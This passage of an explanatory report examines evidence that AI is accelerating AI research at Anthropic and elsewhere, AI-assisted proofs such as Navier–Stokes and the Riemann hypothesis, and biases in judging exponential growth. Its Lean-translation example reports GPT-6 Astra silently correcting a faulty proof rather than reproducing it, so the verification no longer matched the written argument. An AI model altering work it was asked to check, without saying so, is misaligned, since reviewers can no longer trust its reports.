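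The redactions weaken the 80% figure most. Readers can check from the published scores whether the line gets steeper, but they have to trust METR about the cause. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though the companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and might have gained from appearing fast, but in August it had published a lower estimate. Benzinga (2026) reported at the time that Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR later read both the public and private versions of the August report, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates"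 the acceleration. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. This makes deliberate exaggeration less likely, at least in August.

A factor of two matters to Anthropic because of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous models. One threshold in the policy is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On 5 November McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis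 in the coming weeks, including where it stands against the policy.

### From a doubled pace to tenfold researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra makes this argument in three steps. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

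1. **Software is only part of progress.** Models improve through more training computing and through better software. If computing grows no faster than before, software progress has to more than double for the total to double. Cotra puts the necessary increase at 2.5 to 3 times, and widens this to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.
2. **Researchers are only part of software progress.** They also need computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function that gives labour and experiments equal weight. With no extra experiments, labour has to rise by the square of the increase in software progress, or 4 to 9 times.
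3. **Ideas get harder to find.** The gain in labour therefore has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra's rough guess is that labour has to be about ten times its old level.

The arithmetic behind the first step is

rise in software progress = 1 + (overall pace − 1) ÷ software's earlier share of progress

With an overall pace of 2, this gives a software pace of 3 if software used to supply half of all progress, and 2.5 if it supplied two-thirds. The trends that Genewein and colleagues combine imply a software share between 45% and 58%, so Cotra's assumption is reasonable.

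The table applies the first two steps to other estimates of the pace, assuming that AI caused all of the acceleration. Each range runs from the result for a software share of two-thirds to the result for a share of half.

| Overall pace | Rise in software progress | Labour gain, equal weights | Labour gain, labour weighted 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.45–1.6 | 2.1–2.6 | 1.7–2.0 |
| 1.4 | 1.6–1.8 | 2.6–3.2 | 2.0–2.3 |
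| 2 | 2.5–3 | 6.3–9 | 3.7–4.8 |
| 3 | 4–5 | 16–25 | 7–10 |

The answer therefore depends heavily on a pace that METR knows only roughly. At the bottom of METR's range, AI would only have doubled what researchers get done. METR's guess that AI caused 80% of the acceleration also lowers the result. On that guess, a doubled pace requires labour to gain by a factor of only about four or five at equal weights, before the allowance for harder ideas.

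The second step also depends on how easily thinking replaces experiments. With equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited thinking could only double software progress, but doubling the overall pace requires software progress to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If METR is right about both the size of the acceleration and its cause, the elasticity in AI research is probably higher than 0.5. This would be evidence on a question that Whitfill and Wu could not settle. But Anthropic's researchers may also have had a faster-growing supply of computing for experiments, in which case they would have needed less extra thinking.

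Cotra likens a tenfold gain in labour to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, not to having ten times as many researchers. She doubts that Anthropic could have matched this by hiring any number of people. Her "naive extrapolation" is that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. Compounding requires each improvement in AI to keep producing large enough further improvements, and one year of data from one company can't establish that this will happen.

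### What the researchers themselves report

Anthropic employees estimated in October that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. This estimate seems to strongly support Cotra's tenfold figure. It is also double what they reported a few months earlier for another model, Claude Mythos 5.

METR considers the polls very weak evidence. They were informal votes on the company's Slack, and people answered with little thought. A gain for individuals also doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

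Earlier surveys had similar problems. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised a survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses a fourfold productivity gain claimed for an earlier Mythos model, and gives a low-confidence guess that the model sped up researchers' labour by only about 1.55 times.

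When OpenAI asked its researchers how many colleagues they would give up to keep their agents, the median answer implied a gain of only two-thirds. If agents made everyone ten times as fast, the researchers should have been willing to give up far more colleagues. The companies have different models and asked different questions, but the gap is so large that the agreement between the estimates of 10 and 12 is weak evidence.

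### The public record

The public record shows that AI progress sped up earlier because people changed how they build models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined four measures: the ECI, METR's 50% task length, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems. For each measure, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results and checked how well each curve predicted the later ones. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a fixed date.

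Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Two straight lines fitted the data best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other curves that bend upwards also fitted well, so Epoch AI gives no precise rate. It links the change to reasoning models, heavier use of reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts), and more computing spent on each answer.

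WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on training models for these conditions. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change could be hard to detect.

The ECI has not shown a second acceleration since then. The best public score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, which is close to the rate since 2024. The recent trend on METR's graph of Anthropic's models is faster, at 29 points a year, according to a reader who redrew the graph (dprkay 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*).

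Both trends can be right, since the ECI figures track the best public model from any company, while METR tracked only Anthropic and included its unreleased models. Anthropic may also have gained on its competitors for reasons that don't apply to the whole industry. Until other developers open their records in the same way, the evidence for a doubled pace applies only to Anthropic.

### What else could look like acceleration

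Models' index scores can rise faster than their usefulness. If software can check an answer, developers can let a model attempt a problem millions of times and reward the successes. Models then improve most on tasks with checkable answers, which are the kind that benchmarks contain. Epoch AI warns that its three accelerating measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where this method works well.

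Tests also stop distinguishing between good models. In its mathematics index, Epoch AI gives each model an ability *θ* and each question a difficulty *b*, and takes the chance of a correct answer as

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With *a* at 1, a model whose ability is 3 above the difficulty answers correctly 95% of the time. At 5 above, it does so 99% of the time. A large gain in ability thus changes the score very little, and a few faulty questions can hide it. METR has the same difficulty with public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

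An unusually slow early period would also inflate the ratio. If Anthropic has recently gained 29 points a year, a ratio of 1.9 implies that it used to gain about 15. If it would normally have gained 20 in that earlier period but was unlucky or short of computing power, its recent progress would be only 1.45 times the normal rate.

One large discovery can have a similar effect. Suppose an index rises 15 points every year, and a new training method adds another 10 points once. Progress in that year looks 1.7 times as fast as usual, but the next year's gain is 15 points again. Anthropic's Mythos Preview may have been such a case. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic, which interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify in that model to human research. Those people had little help from AI, because the models available at the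 time were less capable.

METR argues that a jump alone can't explain the scores, and dprkay agrees. The reader finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. The newest results are also less independent than they seem, since two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and may be versions of the same trained model. Only about half a year of results follows the jump, so it is too early to say how steep the new slope is.

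A temporary change in training could speed up progress for a sustained period, not just cause a single jump. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's measurements, estimates that task lengths were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing. While that share is small, a company can multiply the computing it uses for reinforcement learning many times without spending much more overall, but once it reaches half of the total, it can at most double unless the total grows too. METR could check for this because it saw Anthropic's computing figures for each kind of training, but the public can't.

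A total can accelerate because a faster-growing company comes to make up more of it. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives an example from revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, combined growth rose towards Anthropic's rate, although neither company had to grow faster than before.

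### Whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself

A research team can work faster with AI without starting an intelligence explosion. In September 2026, before METR's assessment appeared, Naam estimated that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects very rapid progress, and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

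One way to interpret his estimate is through Yudkowsky's *k*, the further improvement that each improvement leads to. The loop sustains itself at a *k* of 1, so Naam's estimate would put it at 0.1 to 0.2 today. Each improvement from outside the loop would then bring a chain of further ones, and the total would be

1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *k*)

or 1.1 to 1.25 times the original improvement. METR's figures suggest that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In the same simple model, that corresponds to a *k* of nearly 0.4, which is well above Naam's estimate but still far below 1.

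This comparison is crude because *k* may change. Better models could raise it by taking over more kinds of research, while harder problems or a shortage of chips could lower it. The mathematical model also assumes that each improvement has already had its full effect, but Anthropic's newest models have only just begun to help with research.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues, addresses the same question more formally by examining when AI's contribution to research would make acceleration self-sustaining. It came out in July, also before METR's assessment, and doesn't settle how strong the feedback is.

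Naam returned to the subject in November, after METR's assessment, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He bases his case on data from OpenAI and Google, and says he uses little or no Anthropic data because the company has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. The redactions therefore make METR's conclusion harder to test as well as to defend.

### Tests of research without people

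Naam's strongest evidence concerns how much research AI can do unaided. On research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they reached 80% success on tasks of roughly 15 minutes. On METR's benchmark, Mythos Preview reached 80% on tasks of about three hours, 12 times as long. The tasks and models differ, but a gap this large is a good reason not to assume that AI can do research tasks alone that are as long as the benchmark tasks it completes.

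Naam estimates that the length of the tasks that agents at OpenAI complete 80% of the time also grew much more slowly between June and October than prominent forecasts implied. But the agents' success rate on tasks of four to eight hours nearly tripled between March and October. An agent can get much better at long tasks and still fail too many short ones to work without supervision.

Anthropic's figures show the same dependence on people. Its models collaborate on or lead more than 90% of its AI research tasks, but Naam points out that the company reports no cases of AI completing a task autonomously. This is consistent with a doubled pace, since METR attributes the gain mainly to AI assisting people.

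Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on larger pieces of research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and Anthropic has since trained stronger models. Still, the two cases suggest that agents can do the engineering before they can produce research that experts accept.

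## Mathematics, software and laboratory science so far

Experts had to read the agents' two papers before rejecting them. In mathematics, a computer can sometimes check a result overnight, while testing a new drug requires waiting to see whether patients recover. If machine labour helps most where results are quick to check, the gains should be largest in mathematics, smaller in software and smallest in laboratories and clinics.

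| Field | Main check | Time it takes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Proof-checking program | Hours to a day | What the proof means and what else it is good for |
| Software | Automated tests | Minutes to hours | Whether the code is easy to maintain and whether anybody wants it |
| Laboratory biology | Experiment | Days to months | Whether the result holds under other conditions |
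| New drugs | Human trials and review | 8.3 years (median) | Rare or late side effects |

### What a proof checker confirms

Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step against basic axioms. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Somebody still has to confirm that the code states the intended theorem.

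AI models now translate many written proofs into Lean, but they can change a proof as they translate it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². The model produced a Lean proof with the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted it, which confirmed the theorem but not the written proof.

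### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a smooth fluid flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in finite time. OpenAI's agents found a flow that breaks down this way under a smooth outside force, which the official problem allows.

After the agents had worked for 88 hours, GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The agents produced about 130 billion tokens. At the public prices Willison used for a similar estimate, the tokens would cost about $6.5 million, which is consistent with the "millions of dollars" that OpenAI executives mentioned in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

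People made the strategic decisions. OpenAI's researchers started the project after hearing rumours that two of the Millennium Prize problems (seven mathematical questions worth $1 million each) had been solved. They told some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to disprove it. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the researchers moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Later they used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to pass the best ideas between groups.

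Mathematicians generally accept the theorem, but they have gained little from it. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes several who believe the proof is correct but find the 166-page paper very hard to learn from. Bastounis and colleagues also showed that the paper and the Lean code differ. In one step, the bound claimed in the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five. The Lean check supports the theorem but doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports OpenAI's explanation that its models may have found two different proofs.

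Credit is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, were working on closely related problems and alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas. OpenAI denies that it looked at their work, but says it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. These figures don't give a success rate, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant.

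OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. A sign error in one argument had spoiled two others that relied on it. The company revised another 14 manuscripts. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

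By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the manuscripts to be right or repairable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. It is unclear how much people contributed. Some of the questions are so specific that several mathematicians suspect the model came up with them itself, and OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked.

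Checking results now takes far longer than producing them. If 58% of the 372 problems still lack a Lean proof, that leaves about 216 problems. At three hours each, the machine work on these took about 27 days. If an expert needed two weeks to check each one, the checking would take one person more than eight years.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, and it limits how unevenly prime numbers can be spread. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper.

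Volunteers checked it within about a day. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they certify four things:

1. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result.
3. Two independent programs confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
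4. Several proof checkers, in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

This is very strong evidence that the proof is correct. The Clay Mathematics Institute will take longer to decide whether to award its prize. Its rules require publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

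The work took six weeks, according to a BBC report cited in Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge chose the approach. He started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof depends on a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers, so he found a chain of transformations to replace it. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be and, by Alpöge's account, "far outpaced" him near the end. He admits he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

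Nobody could read the machine-written draft, which ran to more than 250,000 pages. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the Lean proof to 76,000 lines, as thezvi reports. The theorem is useful even before anyone understands the proof, because mathematicians had already proved many results by assuming it was true.

### How long people would have needed

The speed-up factor of over 1,400 that comes from dividing 167 years by six weeks is meaningless. Few experts worked on the Riemann hypothesis directly, because they saw no way to approach it. The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo also wrote a 900-page draft proof without AI and shared it with others months before Alpöge's announcement. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that mathematicians are still working through the draft. If it is right, people would have had a proof at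 about the same time without Claude.

The baseline for Navier–Stokes may also be short. Fields Medalist Martin Hairer told NPR that everyone expected it to be the next prize problem to be solved.

The physicist Edward Witten gives a better reason to think a shortage of people can delay a result for decades. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. The proof completes a programme that Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, Witten says that with "ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". Five physicists accepted the proof in November after checking that the Lean code stated the right problem, though they don't claim to fully understand the written version. AI may have supplied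 the labour the programme lacked, but Witten doubts that the result will change how physicists work.

### Where the gain in software went

In a study of 802 developers, He and colleagues found that AI use was associated with about twice as many merged contributions (changes accepted into a project's code). MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which coding activity rose by up to 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30% and downloads did not rise to match.

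Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of what happened between coding and release. If coding became 2.8 times as fast, everything else stayed the same and releases came out 1.3 times as often, then coding's original share of the work was

(1 − 1 ÷ 1.3) ÷ (1 − 1 ÷ 2.8) ≈ 0.36

The other 64% would be work such as deciding what to build, reviewing code and testing it. Infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by only 56%. These figures are illustrative, since 180% is the top of the range and developers may also have put more into each release.

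A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, gives an example of the delay. He imagines using AI to make part of his company's code three times faster, but thinks his colleagues might still reject the change because they would have to understand it and trust the AI.

More releases don't create more users, and users have limited time to try new programs. But download counts also don't capture some real gains. The Bun rewrite improved a program that people already used, and some people now write software only for themselves. thezvi mentions Eli Tyre, who spent 70 hours over two months building software that would previously have taken at least 7,000 hours, though that estimate came from an AI model.

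### Laboratories and clinics

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly gave some of 153 novices access to AI models, while the others had only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%).

The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. The models date from mid-2025, and experienced scientists might have benefited more or less than beginners. The trial is still useful because it measured what people managed to do in the lab, whereas most tests of AI in biology use written questions.

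In September 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. Researchers in Copenhagen then told the New York Times that they had studied the system for four years and shared their findings with Claude. If they are right, a fair measure of the speed-up has to include those four years, because Claude might have shortened only the last step of the discovery and not the experiments that led to it.

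AI-designed drugs have reached human trials, but there is little sign that the trials themselves go faster. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target and design the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. The company says it went from finding the target to the first human trial in under 30 months. That is about 2.2 times as fast as the 5.5 years in the drug estimate.

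In a trial with 71 patients, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, the amount of air that patients could breathe out rose by 98 millilitres over 12 weeks in the highest-dose group and fell by 20 in the placebo group. Each group had only about 18 people, so a larger trial is needed to confirm the benefit.

In December 2025 the drug company Takeda reported that zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, had succeeded in phase III trials. Its designers relied heavily on physics simulations as well as machine learning, so people disagree about whether AI designed it. Other drugs have failed. Recursion, a company that uses AI to find drugs, dropped its leading candidate in 2025 when longer follow-up didn't confirm early signs of benefit.

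*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) found that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in phase I. About 40% succeeded in phase II, compared with 28% for drugs in general, but the 40% figure comes from only about ten molecules. So far, AI seems better at designing molecules that are safe enough to test than at predicting which ones will help patients.

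### How far the order holds

The gains roughly follow the expected order, but software is a partial exception. Software tests can run in minutes, faster than the check of the Riemann proof, yet only a small part of the gain reached users. How much of a result's value a check covers seems to matter as much as how fast the check runs. A proof checker shows whether a theorem is true, which is most of what a mathematician wants to know at first, while a software test shows only whether the code does what the test requires.

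Other differences could also explain this order. Mathematics needs no materials, and OpenAI spent millions of dollars on one problem. The studies also measure different things, such as solved problems, merged code and novices' success rates, so they don't provide a single scale for comparing speed-ups across fields.

None of these cases compares the time taken for a whole transition with that of a comparable human effort. The mathematical results cover only discovery, since theorems don't have to be manufactured. The software studies go furthest towards adoption, and in them the gain shrinks at each step. The mathematical results are evidence that machines can do hard theoretical work, but the laboratory evidence is a better guide to how much time they would save on a battery.

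### Hanson's objection

In November 2026 Hanson argued on Overcoming Bias that even a runaway improvement in mathematics and coding would take decades to spread through most of the economy. He compares this situation to a country that trains its people mainly in mathematics and tries to live by selling mathematical advice. He bets that clever people are clever mostly because they have better brains, rather than because they know a few general tricks for learning. If so, a machine that excels at mathematics would still need separate training for most other jobs.

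Hanson also says that total pay for programmers has not risen noticeably, though he would expect it to if AI had made them much more productive. But if programmers become twice as productive and programs cost half as much, total pay rises only if customers buy more than twice as many programs. A reader adds that companies have not yet been through a yearly round of hiring since managers began to adapt to coding agents. Hanson's claim that AI companies' revenue has plateaued is also doubtful. In September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, up from just over $40 billion in August reports.

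Patel offers the best reply to Hanson, although he wasn't answering him. In the passage Noahpinion quotes, Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics because models can practise it thousands of times and check the answers. Once machines match the best human researchers, they could build tens of thousands of times more training environments, which are simulated tasks where a model practises and gets feedback. Even if Hanson is right that every job needs its own training, machines could then provide that training quickly.

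METR's assessment of Anthropic gives some support to the first half of this reply, since it found faster progress on well-specified tasks. The second half is more speculative. It is plausible for bookkeeping, where software can check the answers, but less plausible for managing a hospital ward, where a simulation would have to reproduce how patients and staff behave. Hanson notes that physics simulations have so far brought only limited gains in physical work.

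## Why people underestimate speed-ups

Hanson and Patel have seen much the same AI progress in mathematics and coding, but they expect the coming decades to go very differently. Some of that disagreement is about evidence, but some of it may come from how people judge speed, which psychologists have studied for half a century. Most of their experiments used examples such as pollution figures, savings accounts and car journeys, so applying the results to AI usually means assuming that people make the same mistakes about AI.

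### Exponential growth bias

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked what it would be five years later. The index grows about 2.7-fold each year, so the answer is about 22,000. In tests like this, two-thirds of participants often gave less than a tenth of the correct figure. Explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help.

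Wagenaar thought that people multiply, as they should, but by much too small a number. In his model, they typically use less than a fifth of the true exponent. Someone using a fifth would multiply the pollution index by only 1.22 a year and arrive at about 400, which is less than the 613 given by a straight line through the last two figures. Other psychologists thought that people fit a simpler kind of curve. Keren (1984), in *Do not inflate exponentially the evidence for the polynomial model*, said that the underestimation was well documented but its mental cause was unclear.

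More data can make people underestimate exponential growth even more. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers gave 128 students three, five or seven numbers covering the same rise. Students who saw seven numbers gave answers about a third as large as those who saw three. The students who saw three were more willing to name a large figure, but no better at judging the growth rate. If this carries over to AI, someone who follows every small model update might underestimate the trend more than someone who checks once a year.

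The best measurement of how common the bias is comes from Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*. They paid 569 American adults for accurate answers to ten questions about growing assets. In their model, a person thinks that one dollar at interest rate *i* will after *T* periods be worth

(1 + *ai*)^*T* + (1 − *a*) × *i* × *T*

where *a* is 1 for someone who compounds correctly and 0 for someone who forgets that interest earns interest. One question was about $100 growing by 10% a period for 20 periods. The correct answer is $673, and a person with an *a* of 0 would say $300. The median *a* was 0.6, which gives $401. About a third of the participants ignored compounding completely, and 96% underestimated it to some degree, although they had a week to answer and could use calculators. More educated people did no better.

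People also don't notice that they misjudge exponential growth. In *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence*, Levy and Tasoff (2017) reported a later laboratory experiment in which people were overconfident in their answers and in their ability to work them out with a spreadsheet. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) found that the amount people would pay for help with the arithmetic had little to do with how much it would help them.

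The bias seems to affect real decisions. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) used American surveys from 1977 and 1983 that asked people to estimate loan repayments and the interest rate these implied. Nearly everyone underestimated the rate, and households that made larger errors borrowed more and saved less. This is a correlation, but it remained after Stango and Zinman controlled for many other differences between households.

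### Whether correction works

The COVID-19 pandemic let psychologists study the bias while it mattered. For *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020), Lammers and colleagues asked Americans in March how many coronavirus cases there had been on each of the previous five days. They underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, because they imagined cases rising in a nearly straight line when the real figures curved upwards.

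In two further experiments, Lammers and his co-authors reduced the bias and increased support for social distancing. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, which reports a replication with politics students, explains that they did this by adding steps to the arithmetic.

Phrasing the question differently can also help people estimate exponential growth. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) described a country with 974 cases, growing by 26% a day to about a million in 30 days. Protective measures would cut the growth to 9% a day, leaving about 13,000 cases. Most people greatly underestimated how many cases the measures would prevent. They did better when they were told how many days cases took to double, and the median answer was correct when they were asked how much time the measures would gain (about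 50 days).

Other corrections failed. Levy and Tasoff found that showing some participants a graph of the growth didn't improve their answers. People seem to need help with the calculation itself, or a question they can answer without compounding in their heads.

### One trend, three forecasts

None of these experiments was about AI, but the same bias could distort AI forecasts. In December 2024, by METR's measure, the best available model had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take people 41 minutes. A year later, the best model METR had tested had the same chance on tasks that take people 2 hours and 53 minutes, according to Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025).

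A straight-line forecast adds 132 minutes every year, while a compound forecast multiplies the length by 4.2. The last column also shows compound growth, but if the doubling time, which was just under six months, becomes twice as long in each following year.

| Years ahead | Straight line | Compound | Compound, slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 hours | 12 hours | 5.9 hours |
| 2 | 7.3 hours | 51 hours | 8.5 hours |
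| 3 | 9.5 hours | 217 hours | 10.2 hours |

After three years, the compound forecast is 23 times the straight-line one, but the straight-line forecast is close to the one that assumes a slowdown. Someone who expects tasks of about ten hours may have neglected compounding or may have a good reason to expect a slowdown, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

### Anchoring on the human pace

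In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in the opposite order. The median estimate was 2,250 in the first group and 512 in the second. The correct answer is 40,320. Students apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards by far too little, which Tversky and Kahneman called anchoring.

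A forecaster who starts with a project's usual duration and then adjusts for faster workers could make the same mistake. People who expect large speed-ups also argue that we mistake the pace of human institutions for a property of the problem. For example, the median US federal environmental review took 3.5 years with the staff that agencies, developers and lawyers had, but the environmental questions themselves may need less work than that.

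Vaccines offer a partial test of this argument. In the spring of 2020, American officials spoke of a COVID vaccine within 12 to 18 months. Many experts thought this too optimistic because the fastest vaccine until then had taken about four years. Regulators authorised the first COVID vaccines that December. The experts' doubts were reasonable, since they had seen decades of failure with AIDS, but the time vaccines usually took was a poor guide once money and priorities changed.

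Yudkowsky has used thought experiments to counter this anchoring. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), he imagined a mind like ours running a million times faster. It would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds and a thousand years in under nine hours. It would experience more than 80,000 years between the meetings of a monthly committee.

His 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity* applies the idea to computer chips. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years, and that the researchers who design the chips come to run on them. The first doubling takes two years, but the researchers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year and the one after that six months. All the doublings together take no more than four years. Anyone who assumed that each doubling would take two years would have missed that the time depends on how fast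 the researchers think.

These thought experiments show that the human pace of thinking is not a law of nature, but not how much of a transition consists of thinking. The two years that each doubling takes also include time spent building factories and testing chips. A mind that thinks a million times faster than a human would still have to wait two years for a two-year study of mice, which would feel to it like two million years.

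Anchoring can also make people overestimate. Tversky and Kahneman found that a random number from a wheel of fortune could pull estimates up or down. Someone who first hears that AI will bring a century of progress in a decade may allow for the obstacles and still overestimate the speed-up.

### Progress that is easy to miss

In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky also argues that we judge machines on the wrong scale. We picture a village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other, although the two are close together on a scale that also includes mice and possible future machines. A machine can improve for years but seem to make no progress because it is still worse than any person. When it then passes everybody, it seems to have improved suddenly.

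Machines pass through the human range at different speeds. In chess, a program first beat a human in a tournament in 1967, but none beat the world champion in a match until 30 years later. In Go, the program AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015 and one of the world's best players only five months later. The argument is a good reason to prepare for leaps, but someone who had relied on it in 1967 would have expected a machine to beat the world chess champion far too soon.

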